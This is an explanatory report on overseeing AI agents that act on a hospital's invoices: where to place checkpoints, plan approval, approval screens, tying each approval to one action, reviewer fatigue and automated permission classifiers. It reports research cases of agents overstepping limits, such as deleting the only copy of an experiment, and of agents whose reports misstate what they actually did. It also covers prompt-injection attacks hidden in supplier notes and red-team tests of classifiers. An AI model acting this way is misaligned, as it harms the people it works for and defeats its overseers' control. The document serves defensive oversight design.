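
### The study with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then tested the model's schedules on 48 people from a university community. Each participant supervised a simulated agent in three kinds of task, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. Both versions had an error in the same position, but their content differed so that participants couldn't rely on remembering the answer. The researchers varied the order of the tasks and schedules, and added one run without an error.

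| Task | Steps | Each step right | Time saved by intermediate checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a shopping cart | 8 | 87.5% | 17.4% |
| Editing an image | 12 | 91% | 7.5% |
| Playing the cooking game Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 15.6% |

Overall, the average time fell from 265 seconds to 229, or 13.54%. People spent more time confirming but less time diagnosing and redoing, and each confirmation was 38% quicker because there was less to look at. Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

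Afterwards, 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their work. Participants were less reliable at judging where to check. They expected shopping to need few checks because it seemed easy, but it had the lowest success rate per step.

The 13.54% saving applies only to runs that contain an error, because every run in the comparison had one. At the success rates in the table, about a third of real runs would have no error, and intermediate checks would only slow those down. The hospital's agent makes far fewer mistakes than the simulated agents, so it would save less.

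The model also counts the agent's working time as the user's. In the study, 78% of the time was spent waiting for the agent, but a clerk can deal with other invoices while the agent redoes a step. If the clerk loses little time by waiting, finding an error late does less harm than the model suggests. But the model also omits the effort of returning to a half-forgotten task at each checkpoint.

### Errors nobody recognises

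The model assumes that results are clearly right or wrong, that users inspect the steps in order, and that one error spoils everything after it. The last assumption is somewhat pessimistic, since agents in the study by Rahman and colleagues sometimes recovered by themselves. The model also assumes that a user who checks a wrong result will recognise the error, which is the most doubtful assumption.

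Even in the small study that inspired the model, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. Some saw the agent carry on after a mistake and expected it to correct itself. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people who read an agent's list of steps missed small errors with large effects. A new interface helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

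A missed error does extra damage under this model, because the user treats everything before a passed checkpoint as correct. If the clerk approves the expired price list after step 2 and later notices that the balance looks wrong, they will search from step 3 onward and miss the cause. At each checkpoint, the clerk should have something to compare the result with, such as the date on the signed contract. If a later search finds nothing, the clerk should also check the steps before the last checkpoint.

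### Steps that need a check whatever the schedule says

The model also assumes that the agent can repair any error by redoing the work, so a mistake only takes up time. That is true of steps 1 to 5 of the wholesaler's account, but redoing step 6 doesn't bring back a payment. The model also places each checkpoint after a step has run. If the agent were 99% reliable at all six steps, the fastest schedule under the same time assumptions would be a single check after step 6, when the payment had already gone out.

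The harness should therefore hold step 6 until a clerk has approved the draft, however reliable the agent is. Errors accumulate across steps, so if each of the first five is right 99% of the time, the draft is right only 95% of the time. At 500 euros per wrong payment, the expected loss is about 24 euros, nearly five times the cost of a review.

Zhou and colleagues leave such mandatory checks to future work. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even when its classifier is on. The hospital can set the mandatory checkpoints first, then use the model to decide whether the reversible steps between them need more checkpoints. If a task ends in ten payments, the agent should draft all ten before it sends any, so that one checkpoint covers them.

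Planned checkpoints can't protect against irreversible steps that nobody anticipated. In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, an agent ran out of disk space while building a software project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark still scored the run as solved. A check at the end would have come too late, and checkpoints based on the expected steps would not have stopped the agent before the deletion. Only a rule that holds or blocks deletions would have helped.

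### Approving the plan first

The earliest checkpoint comes before the agent starts work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who draft plans with their agents to agree on the requirements and make later oversight easier. At the hospital, the agent might propose to settle the account "using the price list of January 2025". A clerk who knows that the wholesaler signed a new contract in March can correct the plan in seconds, so nobody has to diagnose the error or redo the work later.

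In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests, and took this as evidence that people examine plans more critically. This is plausible because a plan describes the whole task in ordinary language and arrives while the user is thinking about the goal, whereas a permission request may show one technical command in the middle of other work.

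The comparison doesn't prove that people catch more errors in plans. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user rejects a plan in Claude Code by choosing "No, keep planning" and telling the agent what to change. Many rejections may therefore be revision requests, and one task can produce several. Users may also reject few permission requests because most are harmless, whereas almost any plan can be improved. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans were faulty, or how many faulty plans users approved. Separately, helping with a plan may change how much people trust the agent.

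A plan also leaves out details that can be disastrous if wrong. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level argument. The step "Pay the wholesaler the balance" looks the same whether the agent will use the right account number or a fraudster's.

Approving a plan should therefore not remove the check on the payment. It is easy to confuse approving a plan with removing later checks, because Claude Code's approval prompt also sets how closely the user will supervise the work that follows. One option approves the plan and starts auto mode, and another has the user approve each edit. At the hospital, rule 3 should hold the payment whichever option the clerk chooses.

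### When the agent departs from the plan

A plan in an agent's prompt is an instruction that the agent may not follow. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs in which a coding agent tried to fix software bugs, mostly with a plan in its prompt. The agents skipped, reordered and added phases. Agents that followed the standard plan generally fixed more bugs, and repeating the plan every five steps raised success further. But agents did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan, so a reviewer who deletes a test from a plan to save time may make the result worse.

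Agents follow longer plans less reliably. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open models write a plan and then carry out the task with that plan in the prompt. On three of four benchmarks, the models completed all the planned steps in order in 12% to 45% of runs. On simulated household tasks, they did so for 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but for 5% to 21% of plans with six or seven. These figures are rough, because the automatic check agreed only weakly with human judges, who agreed about as weakly with each other.

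Plan quality, as judged by a language model, was also a poor predictor of success. Its correlation with the outcome on the household tasks was never above 0.18. Enforcing the plan's structure helped more. DeepSeek-V4's success rate on these tasks rose from 48% to 84% when the software assigned each subgoal in turn instead of leaving the plan in the prompt.

An agent should sometimes depart from its plan, for example when it finds an invoice missing. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) reports that agents in real coding sessions abandoned an average of 27.7% of the steps they had stated. Developers were no more likely to correct an agent's code later when it had strayed further from its plan.

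The hospital therefore needs to distinguish harmless changes from those that need new approval. When the clerk approves the plan for the wholesaler's account, the harness can turn the plan's important terms into temporary rules: this supplier, this price list, the account on file, and no more than 40,000 euros. The agent may then look up records in any order, but a draft for 46,000 euros goes back to the clerk.

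The clerk shouldn't rely on the agent to report such changes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its final report resembled the plan instead of its actual work. So at the last checkpoint, the harness should compare the approved plan with its own log of tool calls and show the clerk every difference that affects the payment.

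## What the reviewer is shown and how the answer returns

A held payment is only as safe as the decision the reviewer makes about it, and that depends on what the reviewer sees. Suppose Veltman Medical, which sells infusion pumps, bills the hospital 18,000 euros, and its bank details changed three days ago. Rules 3 and 4 both hold the payment. A poor request for approval might be:

> The agent proposes to pay Veltman Medical. "I matched the invoice to an approved order and verified the supplier's new bank details." Do you approve or reject this payment?

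The reviewer can do little except trust it. It leaves out the amount and the account, and "verified" could mean anything. Perhaps the agent compared the invoice with the supplier register, where the new number came from the same forged letter. A good request gives the reviewer something to check:

| Part | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Action | Pay 18,000 euros for invoice VM-2291 to Veltman Medical, account ending in 4471 |
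| Effect | The money leaves today and comes back only if the account holder returns it |
| Why the harness held it | 2,000 euros or more (rule 3); account changed three days ago (rule 4) |
| Evidence for | Order 7702 is for six pumps at 3,000 euros each, and the equipment store recorded six pumps on Monday |
| Evidence against | The last 14 payments went to an account ending in 0926; the request to change it came from an email address not on file |
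| Not known | Whether Veltman asked for the change; a clerk approved it, but the log shows no phone call |
| Choices | Approve; refuse with a reason; keep on hold and phone Veltman on the number on file since 2021; pass to someone else |
| If nobody answers | The invoice stays unpaid; the deputy finance manager gets the request at 15:00 tomorrow; the invoice is due on Friday, with a 40-euro late fee |

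The right choice is now fairly obvious, because a phone call takes a few minutes and waiting for it costs the hospital at most 40 euros.

### Facts from the records

The model that proposed the payment also wrote the sentence about verified bank details, so a letter that fooled the model will affect both. Holloran (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals*, advises developers to show the reviewer the tool's actual arguments and the impact as calculated by ordinary code. A reviewer would quickly spot the error in "Refund $940.00 of $94.00", but a model's statement that it is processing the customer's refund would not reveal it.

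An agent's account can also be wrong even when no attacker is involved. In one of the studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a participant ordering food read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart held only two.

The harness can avoid both problems by filling in the request itself. It copies the amount and account from the held tool call, then looks up the order, the delivery and the account's history. It should compare the account with the one the hospital paid before, not just with the register.

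*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends always accompanying "verified" with who or what did the checking, what evidence was used, and how independent the check was of the agent. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly concludes that reviewers of AI-written code need evidence that lets them challenge an assurance without relying on another generated explanation.

AWS lists the agent's reasoning among the things a review request should contain. The reasoning is useful when the agent escalated because it was unsure, for example about an order for the "same quantity as last time", since no record contains that doubt. The harness should label the reasoning as the agent's view and put it below the facts.

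### A trial of four approval screens

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much the contents of a request matter. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A supplier's note with hidden instructions leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. Only the file's history reveals the problem, because the tool, the recipient and the file name are all fine.

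The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four screens. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| User's original restriction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
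| Same facts, joined into one consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

On the fourth screen, a sentence above the buttons explained that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor. The sentence linked to the logged events it was based on, and the reviewer had to judge whether the user had allowed sending it.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of connecting those facts is less certain. After adjustment, the difference between the last two screens was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When violations ran through several intermediate steps, volunteers let through 7 of 30 with each screen. They also saw far more harmful requests than a clerk would, which probably kept them alert.

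Even so, the hospital has good reason to use the fuller screen. At 75 requests a day, the extra 17 seconds per request would add up to about 21 minutes.

A sentence about consequences requires the harness to know where each file came from. Hossain and colleagues' recorder logs the tool calls themselves and never uses the agent's description of them. If *L*(*z*) is the set of sources behind file *z*, and the agent writes *z* from inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, then

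*L*(*z*) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ).

The new file inherits every source, even if the agent copied nothing from some of them. This can cause false alarms, but it prevents a sensitive source from dropping out of the history. The software then classifies the pending action as allowed, a violation or unknown. Of 120 scripted violations, it flagged 107, missed 7 and classified 6 as unknown. For violations that depended on earlier steps, it flagged 69 of 80 when the records were complete but only 51 when they had gaps. The request should therefore mark missing evidence, as the "not known" row does for Veltman.

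### Choosing a reviewer and a deadline

The reviewer must be competent to judge the request and have the authority to decide it. Holloran points out that a support worker who approves a 5,000-dollar refund they could not issue themselves has gained a power through the agent. If the hospital's clerks may pay up to 10,000 euros, the Veltman request has to go to the finance manager. The clerk who approved the new bank details should not review it, because they would be checking their own decision.

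Some requests need approval from two people. Cloudflare's sample code for requests with several approvers rejects a second approval from the same person, and a sample policy from Microsoft requires two approvers within 30 minutes. The hospital could have the equipment store confirm the delivery and the finance manager confirm the account, so that each checks something they know about.

Cloudflare also shows how to send a reminder after four hours and pass the request to a manager after 24. Fixed delays like these are too slow for an invoice due tonight, so it is better to count back from the deadline. If payments leave at 17:00 and a substitute needs two hours, the substitute must have the request by 15:00. The substitute also needs the same authority as the first reviewer, or they won't be allowed to answer the request.

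If the substitute doesn't answer either, the harness should leave the invoice unpaid. Paying by default would be cheaper only if the expected loss from fraud were below the late fee. For an 18,000-euro payment and a 40-euro fee, the chance of fraud would have to be under 40/18,000, or about 0.2%, and nobody can assume that about a new account unconfirmed by phone.

### Pausing and resuming

The reviewer may take days to answer, so the harness saves the task's state, including the pending tool call with its exact arguments, and stops until the answer arrives.

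How the harness resumes after approval affects how current the agent's information is. Cloudflare's tool for agents that write code reruns the agent's program from the beginning, using saved results for calls that had already finished, and then carries out the approved call. This avoids repeating earlier actions, but if the program looked something up on Friday and the reviewer approves the call on Monday, the program still uses Friday's result.

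Before paying, the harness must therefore check the facts again:

- Is the invoice still open, or did a clerk pay it by hand?
- Is the account in the register still the one the reviewer saw?
- Is the order still valid?
- Does the reviewer still have the authority to approve the payment?

If any answer has changed, the approval lapses and the reviewer gets a new request that highlights the difference. Unrelated changes, such as a corrected street name in Veltman's record, shouldn't have this effect.

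### One approval for one action

An approval to pay Veltman 18,000 euros must not cover a payment of 19,000 euros or a second payment of 18,000. European payment law addresses a similar problem in *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, which ties the code that confirms an online payment to a specific amount and payee. Changing either makes the code invalid.

The hospital's harness can do this with a hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from data and that changes if any of the data changes. When it displays the request, it stores

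*h* = hash(tool, account, amount, invoice number, request number).

The harness carries out the payment only if the pending call still produces *h* and the approval hasn't expired or been used. The invoice number distinguishes two equal payments to the same supplier. An approval should count as used only when the payment succeeds, not when it is attempted, so that the harness can retry after a timeout with the same idempotency key.

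Small gaps can undo this protection. TYPO3's *ADR-132*, a design record from an open-source content management system, describes two approval screens, only one of which used a fingerprint. The other sent just a task number and a yes or no, so it could approve actions it had never displayed. On the first screen, the software compared fingerprints before it claimed the task for execution, so the action could change in between. The comparison and the claim have to happen in a single step.

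Optional fields can also make an approval too broad. A package documented on pkg.go.dev gives each approval a single-use number and an expiry time, and restricts it to one computer. But if a developer leaves the field for the action's details empty, the approval covers any action with the same name and scope. At the hospital, approval for one payment could then be used for a payment to anyone.

The harness should also record who approved what, when and why. IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an early draft rather than a standard, proposes that the approver sign the exact action, so that an auditor or a bank could check the approval without trusting the hospital's software.

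### Magentic-UI

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed systems for user permissions, compares them with five commercial agents, and finds sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control. Magentic-UI (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), a research prototype for agents that browse the web, write code and handle files, was an early attempt to close some of these gaps.

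The agent first drafts a plan in plain language, which the user can edit and must accept. While the agent works, the user can pause it or take over its browser. Developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. "Always" actions wait for the user's approval, "never" actions run at once, and a language model decides whether "maybe" actions need approval.

The researchers tested how much a user's help improved the agent's answers to 162 general research questions, with a second language model playing the user. The agent answered 30.3% correctly alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had a written plan for each question, although it asked for help in only 10% of tasks.

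The gain is less impressive than it sounds because the simulated user did more than answer those questions. It also gave feedback on plans, sometimes gave the answer away by accident, and in 18% of tasks supplied the final answer because the agent had none. A simulated user that lacked the written plans but used a stronger model than the agent's raised the score to 42.6%. These results don't measure how much time a real person would spend, and the agent's model, GPT-4o, is now old.

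A study with 12 real people was more useful for designing requests. Four wanted an option besides approving and rejecting, such as changing the proposed action. Six thought that approving an item for a shopping cart was unnecessary. Three found it excessive to have to approve a changed plan after asking for the change.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a later paper on the same system, tried to make the agent's record easier to check. In a small test, people rejected 65% of wrong answers when the screen listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and 39% when it showed a flowchart of the agent's steps. This comparison is rough because the tasks differed between screens. Several participants had accepted wrong answers because the steps looked reasonable. They valued seeing the assumptions, and one praised the list for showing what the agent had failed to find.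 But the new interface built on this design made people more confident in the agent even when they had missed an error.

Microsoft's *Magentic-UI* page now describes a version that runs on smaller models on the user's own computer. It keeps the shared planning and approvals, and adds steps for long-running monitoring.

### RecSys Factory

*RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) describes a platform at Tencent for running recommender systems, the software that selects what each customer sees. If a training job fails, a language model reads the logs and sends an approval card to the company's chat. The card contains a diagnosis, suggested new settings, the number of retries so far, and links to approve, reject or supply different settings.

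Approval adds the new settings to the saved state and restarts the training. If the model's confidence is below 0.4, the card disables the approve button, and the operator has to write the settings. This prevents quick approval of low-confidence settings, but doesn't guard against wrong settings proposed with high confidence.

Ao and colleagues believe that specific diagnoses get more approvals than vague ones, but they give no figures. More approvals aren't necessarily better, since a specific diagnosis can be wrong. The diagnosis is the model's own account, though it should cite log excerpts that the operator can check.

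Each card's identifier comes from a hash of its contents. The platform ignores a repeated answer to the same card, so a double click on "approve" counts once. But an approval followed by a rejection counts as two different answers, and Ao and colleagues don't guarantee the order in which the platform handles them. The hospital should let a rejection cancel an earlier approval until the payment goes out.

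The platform was in use for 78 days, but the pilot of the approval process lasted only eight, with 16 runs from two test accounts. Nine runs finished, three stopped during training, and three stopped earlier. The remaining run was still waiting because nobody had answered its card. The pilot was too small to measure approval rates or response times. It shows that the cards can work technically, and the unanswered card shows why a request needs a deadline and a substitute reviewer.

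### Grouping requests and handing them over

If five Veltman invoices are waiting because of the same new account, one phone call can settle them all, so the harness should present them together. Two participants in the Magentic-UI study preferred to get several questions in one interruption. Grouping unrelated payments is riskier, because a reviewer who sees 30 invoices with one button to approve them all may miss a false invoice.

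The approval must still cover each payment exactly. For batches, payment law requires a code specific to the total amount and the payees, according to a published question to the EBA, the European Union's banking regulator. Such a code would not detect a swap between two suppliers' amounts, since the total and the payees stay the same, so the hospital's fingerprint should include every line. Reviewers should also be able to remove one payment and approve the rest, which produces a new fingerprint.

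Several people often handle the same request. Suppose the finance manager phones Veltman at 14:00, gets no answer and goes home. If the request has no record of that call, the deputy will start over. The harness should keep the reviewers' notes with the request, under a short summary of what they have checked, what is still open, and what has changed since the last person looked. Some people in the Magentic-UI study struggled to work out what had happened while they were away, and two suggested a summary of this kind. An auditor or developer can still open the full log with one click.

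The agent also needs the answer in a form it can use. A bare refusal may lead it to repeat the request, so Holloran suggests returning a short reason, such as "amount exceeds order total". The reason should explain what would make the payment acceptable, because a reason like "over the 2,000-euro limit" might only lead the agent to split the invoice.

### From an answer to a rule

Suppose Veltman confirms the new account by phone, and the finance manager approves the payment. Rule 4 will hold Veltman's other payments for another 27 days, although the manager now knows the account is genuine. The harness can offer two choices:

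| Choice | What it covers | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| This payment only | Invoice VM-2291 | The exception ends when the payment goes out |
| Propose a rule | Later payments to the confirmed account | The finance director gets a draft with its test results |

By default, an approval should apply only to the payment under review, because someone who approves one payment has usually thought about only that payment. If the manager chooses to make the approval a general rule, a model can draft the rule, and the hospital then tests it like any other change.

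The draft should exempt the account ending in 4471 from the 30-day wait, not Veltman as a supplier. If a fraudster gets the details changed again next week, the exemption won't apply to the new account, and rule 4 will hold the next payment.

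## How well people review agents, and what automated checks add

A well-written request helps only if the reviewer reads it. The hospital's clerks decide 75 requests a day. Since the agent is nearly always right, a clerk who approves every request without reading it will seldom notice any difference.

### A trial with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published a trial of how often people catch a dangerous request. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment, where they answered permission prompts. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the vendor was interested in their approvals. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it would not have run anything harmful.

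The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. It allowed 6 that testers had refused. Testers and the classifier therefore both stopped 137 commands, and neither stopped 110.

A harness can combine a person and a classifier in different ways, with very different results:

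| Who decides | Dangerous commands stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 143 | 13.6% |
| The classifier alone | 937 | 89.0% |
| Either one can block | 943 | 89.6% |
| The person can overrule the classifier's blocks, and sees nothing else | 137 | 13.0% |

The last row assumes that the person approves as readily as the testers did, though someone who sees a warning from the classifier would probably look harder. Even so, overruling a block should require something more than a click, such as a typed reason or a second clerk's agreement.

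The testers refused only six (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. Commands that get past the classifier may therefore also be harder for people to recognise.

Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, but after 50 or more prompts they refused it only about 5% of the time. The classifier's rate stayed the same. The hospital's break-even rate of 1 wrong payment in 100 assumed a perfect reviewer. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of wrong payments, the break-even rate would rise to about 1 in 14, and if they caught 5%, to 1 in 5.

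The hospital's clerks may well do better than the testers, who had no data of their own to lose. A clerk knows the suppliers and may have to explain a loss. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned the timing at random. Anthropic was also judging its own product. It gives no false alarm rate for the trial, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Still, the classifier scored more than six times as high as the testers.

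The day after the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison accepted that people tire of confirming actions, but pointed out that the classifier still let 11% of the commands through. He also asked for independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider safety claims.

Developers' accounts of their own habits make the low catch rate more plausible. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review, such as running privileged commands or reading secret files. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely to say this as the rest (61% versus 67%, a difference that could be chance).

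Developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents weren't more careful either. Of this group, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't heard of one. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. The survey relies on volunteers' self-reports, so it can't show what causes these habits. It does suggest that a talk about invoice fraud won't be enough to make clerks check account numbers.

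### How the classifier decides

Most of a coding agent's actions never reach the classifier in Anthropic's auto mode. The agent can read and search files without a check, and can also edit files inside the project folder, where version control can undo a mistake. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services go to the classifier. First, a fast filter answers only yes or no, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the filter would block an action, the model then reasons step by step about the same information and may allow the action.

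Anthropic tested both stages on its employees' ordinary tool calls, on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what a user wanted, and on artificial attempts to leak data:

| Check | False alarms in 10,000 ordinary calls | Missed, of 52 overreaching actions | Missed, of 1,000 artificial leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. If these rates held at the hospital and the classifier checked all 10,000 daily calls, the fast filter alone would stop about 850 harmless calls a day, and the two stages together about 40. If a clerk had to clear each false alarm for 5 euros, the second stage would save about 4,050 euros a day. It would also miss another 10.4% of the harmful calls. At 500 euros per missed call, that adds an average of 52 euros of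 damage for every harmful call the agent makes. The second stage would therefore save money overall if fewer than about 78 calls a day were harmful.

A false change to a bank record can cost 10,000 euros. At that cost, the fast filter alone is cheaper if more than about 1 change in 2,600 is false. A classifier should be stricter for such actions than for routine ones, even if it uses the same model for both.

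The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so that neither the agent's justifications nor hostile text can influence it. When Anthropic also gave it the agent's messages and the tools' results, it got worse at catching overreach. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the least overreach but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for, because it didn't have their messages.

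The agent still reads the tools' results, so a separate program scans them for hidden instructions and adds a warning. The classifier doesn't receive those results, so it can't always determine where a detail came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or guessed it.

### Real sessions and deliberate attacks

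Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 in which users approved actions manually with sessions run in auto mode. It used only sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the harm and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

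This comparison covers real work, unlike the trial, but users chose their own mode. Someone working on a live database may prefer to approve each step, and such a session can do more damage regardless of who approves the actions. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode causes harm overall.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting deliberate attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. When Apollo retested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. That figure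 includes the attacks Anthropic had worked on, so the result on the unseen ones is better evidence of a general improvement.

Anthropic also paid another company, Trajectory Labs, to test 72 scenarios in which a web page or other outside source contained hidden instructions, with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without the classifier, so the classifier had almost no successful attacks left to prevent. The benefit of an automated check is clearer in the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks on it succeeded in 19% of attempts with full access and in 5.8% with Codex's automated reviewer on. OpenAI updated that reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the 5.8% figure may be out of date.

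### When nobody has stated the limits

The commands in Anthropic's trial were clearly dangerous. The automated checks did much worse in two independent evaluations, where the requests left the limits unclear.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cleaning up old files or restarting services, without saying exactly which files or services the user meant. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because its classifier didn't check edits inside the project folder, which made up 37% of all actions that changed something. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file. Among the actions the classifier did check, it still missed 70% of those that went too far. Ji and colleagues say that this reflects a different kind of task and doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%.

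Unchecked edits like these could also happen at the hospital. If the agent can change the supplier register both through a tool and by uploading a spreadsheet, the harness has to check both routes.

In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, on the same tasks. The three approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authorization. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't state this limit, and the checker approved deleting a colleague's.

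Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool's output. Yang and colleagues therefore added one sentence to each request that stated what the agent was allowed to change, and had the checkers judge the same actions again:

| Checker | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, limits stated |
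|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Using a stronger model was no substitute for adding that sentence. With the original requests, stronger checkers missed about as much as before in Codex and Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to give any detailed judgments, and Claude Code treats those refusals as blocks. As a result, it also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions in another set of tasks.

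More information helped only after the limits were clear. In a common test with nine models, stating the limits cut the miss rate from 58% to 9%, and also showing the checker the tools' outputs cut it to 2%. The second result is a reason to question Anthropic's policy of hiding those outputs, and another reason for the hospital's harness to look up a few facts itself and pass them to the classifier.

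In one run with the limits stated, Codex's checker identified 76 of 84 actions as having little authorisation but also approved 16 of them, usually because the possible damage seemed small or reversible. At the hospital, even a 40-euro payment should wait for a clerk if nobody authorised it.

The limits also helped the agents. When all three agents repeated the tasks with the extra sentence, none proposed an action that exceeded the limits in 384 runs. The hospital's instructions should state their limits too, as in "pay this month's overdue invoices for the surgery department, if they match an approved order".

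These results come from tasks written to be ambiguous, and only 24 of Claude Code's actions went too far. The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were more complete than most users' instructions would be. Neither evaluation tested people on the same actions. When the limits are unclear, asking the person who gave the instruction may work better than any classifier, because that person knows whose files they meant.

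A checker can also fail because the same command is safe in one place and harmful in another. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) pairs each dangerous task with a harmless version that has the same request and the same command but calls a different tool. Checkers that read only the text tended to block both versions. Checkers that predicted the command's effects prevented more harm but still blocked harmless versions. Those that used its observed effects did better at both preventing harm and allowing harmless tasks.

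### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", which would make the falling catch rate predictable. In their account, an agent's user has to pursue their own goal while judging each action as an expert would, following a long plan and anticipating damage, and the material arrives faster than anyone can read it. People then fall back on quick habits. Over time, they also lose the skill to judge the work, as Bainbridge warned.

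They add that this decline could reinforce itself. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, a tired user's quick approval counts as a success. The agent may then learn to write confident requests that are easy to skim, which users approve even more quickly.

The evidence that Mitchell and colleagues give for this argument varies widely in strength. For quick habits, they cite experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and passing tests as proof that its code was correct. For loss of skill, they cite research on students who relied on chatbots and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. The students and essay writers were using AI for their own work, not approving an agent's actions. Mitchell and colleagues describe the feedback loop as a possibility but have not observed it.

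Medical studies offer better measurements of the separate effects, including automation bias, the over-reliance that overseers are meant to watch for under Article 14. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

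Real systems make far fewer errors, and no patient depended on these ratings, so the size of the drop may not apply to a clinic. But it suggests that expertise gives only partial protection. Training may not give full protection either. In another trial, wrong suggestions worsened physicians' reasoning even though all 44 had completed 20 hours of training on AI. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. In a separate experiment, wrong advice did about as much harm when physicians thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from a machine.

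The evidence on loss of skill is mixed. Sánchez describes a study of four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. A change in the mix of patients could explain some of that fall.

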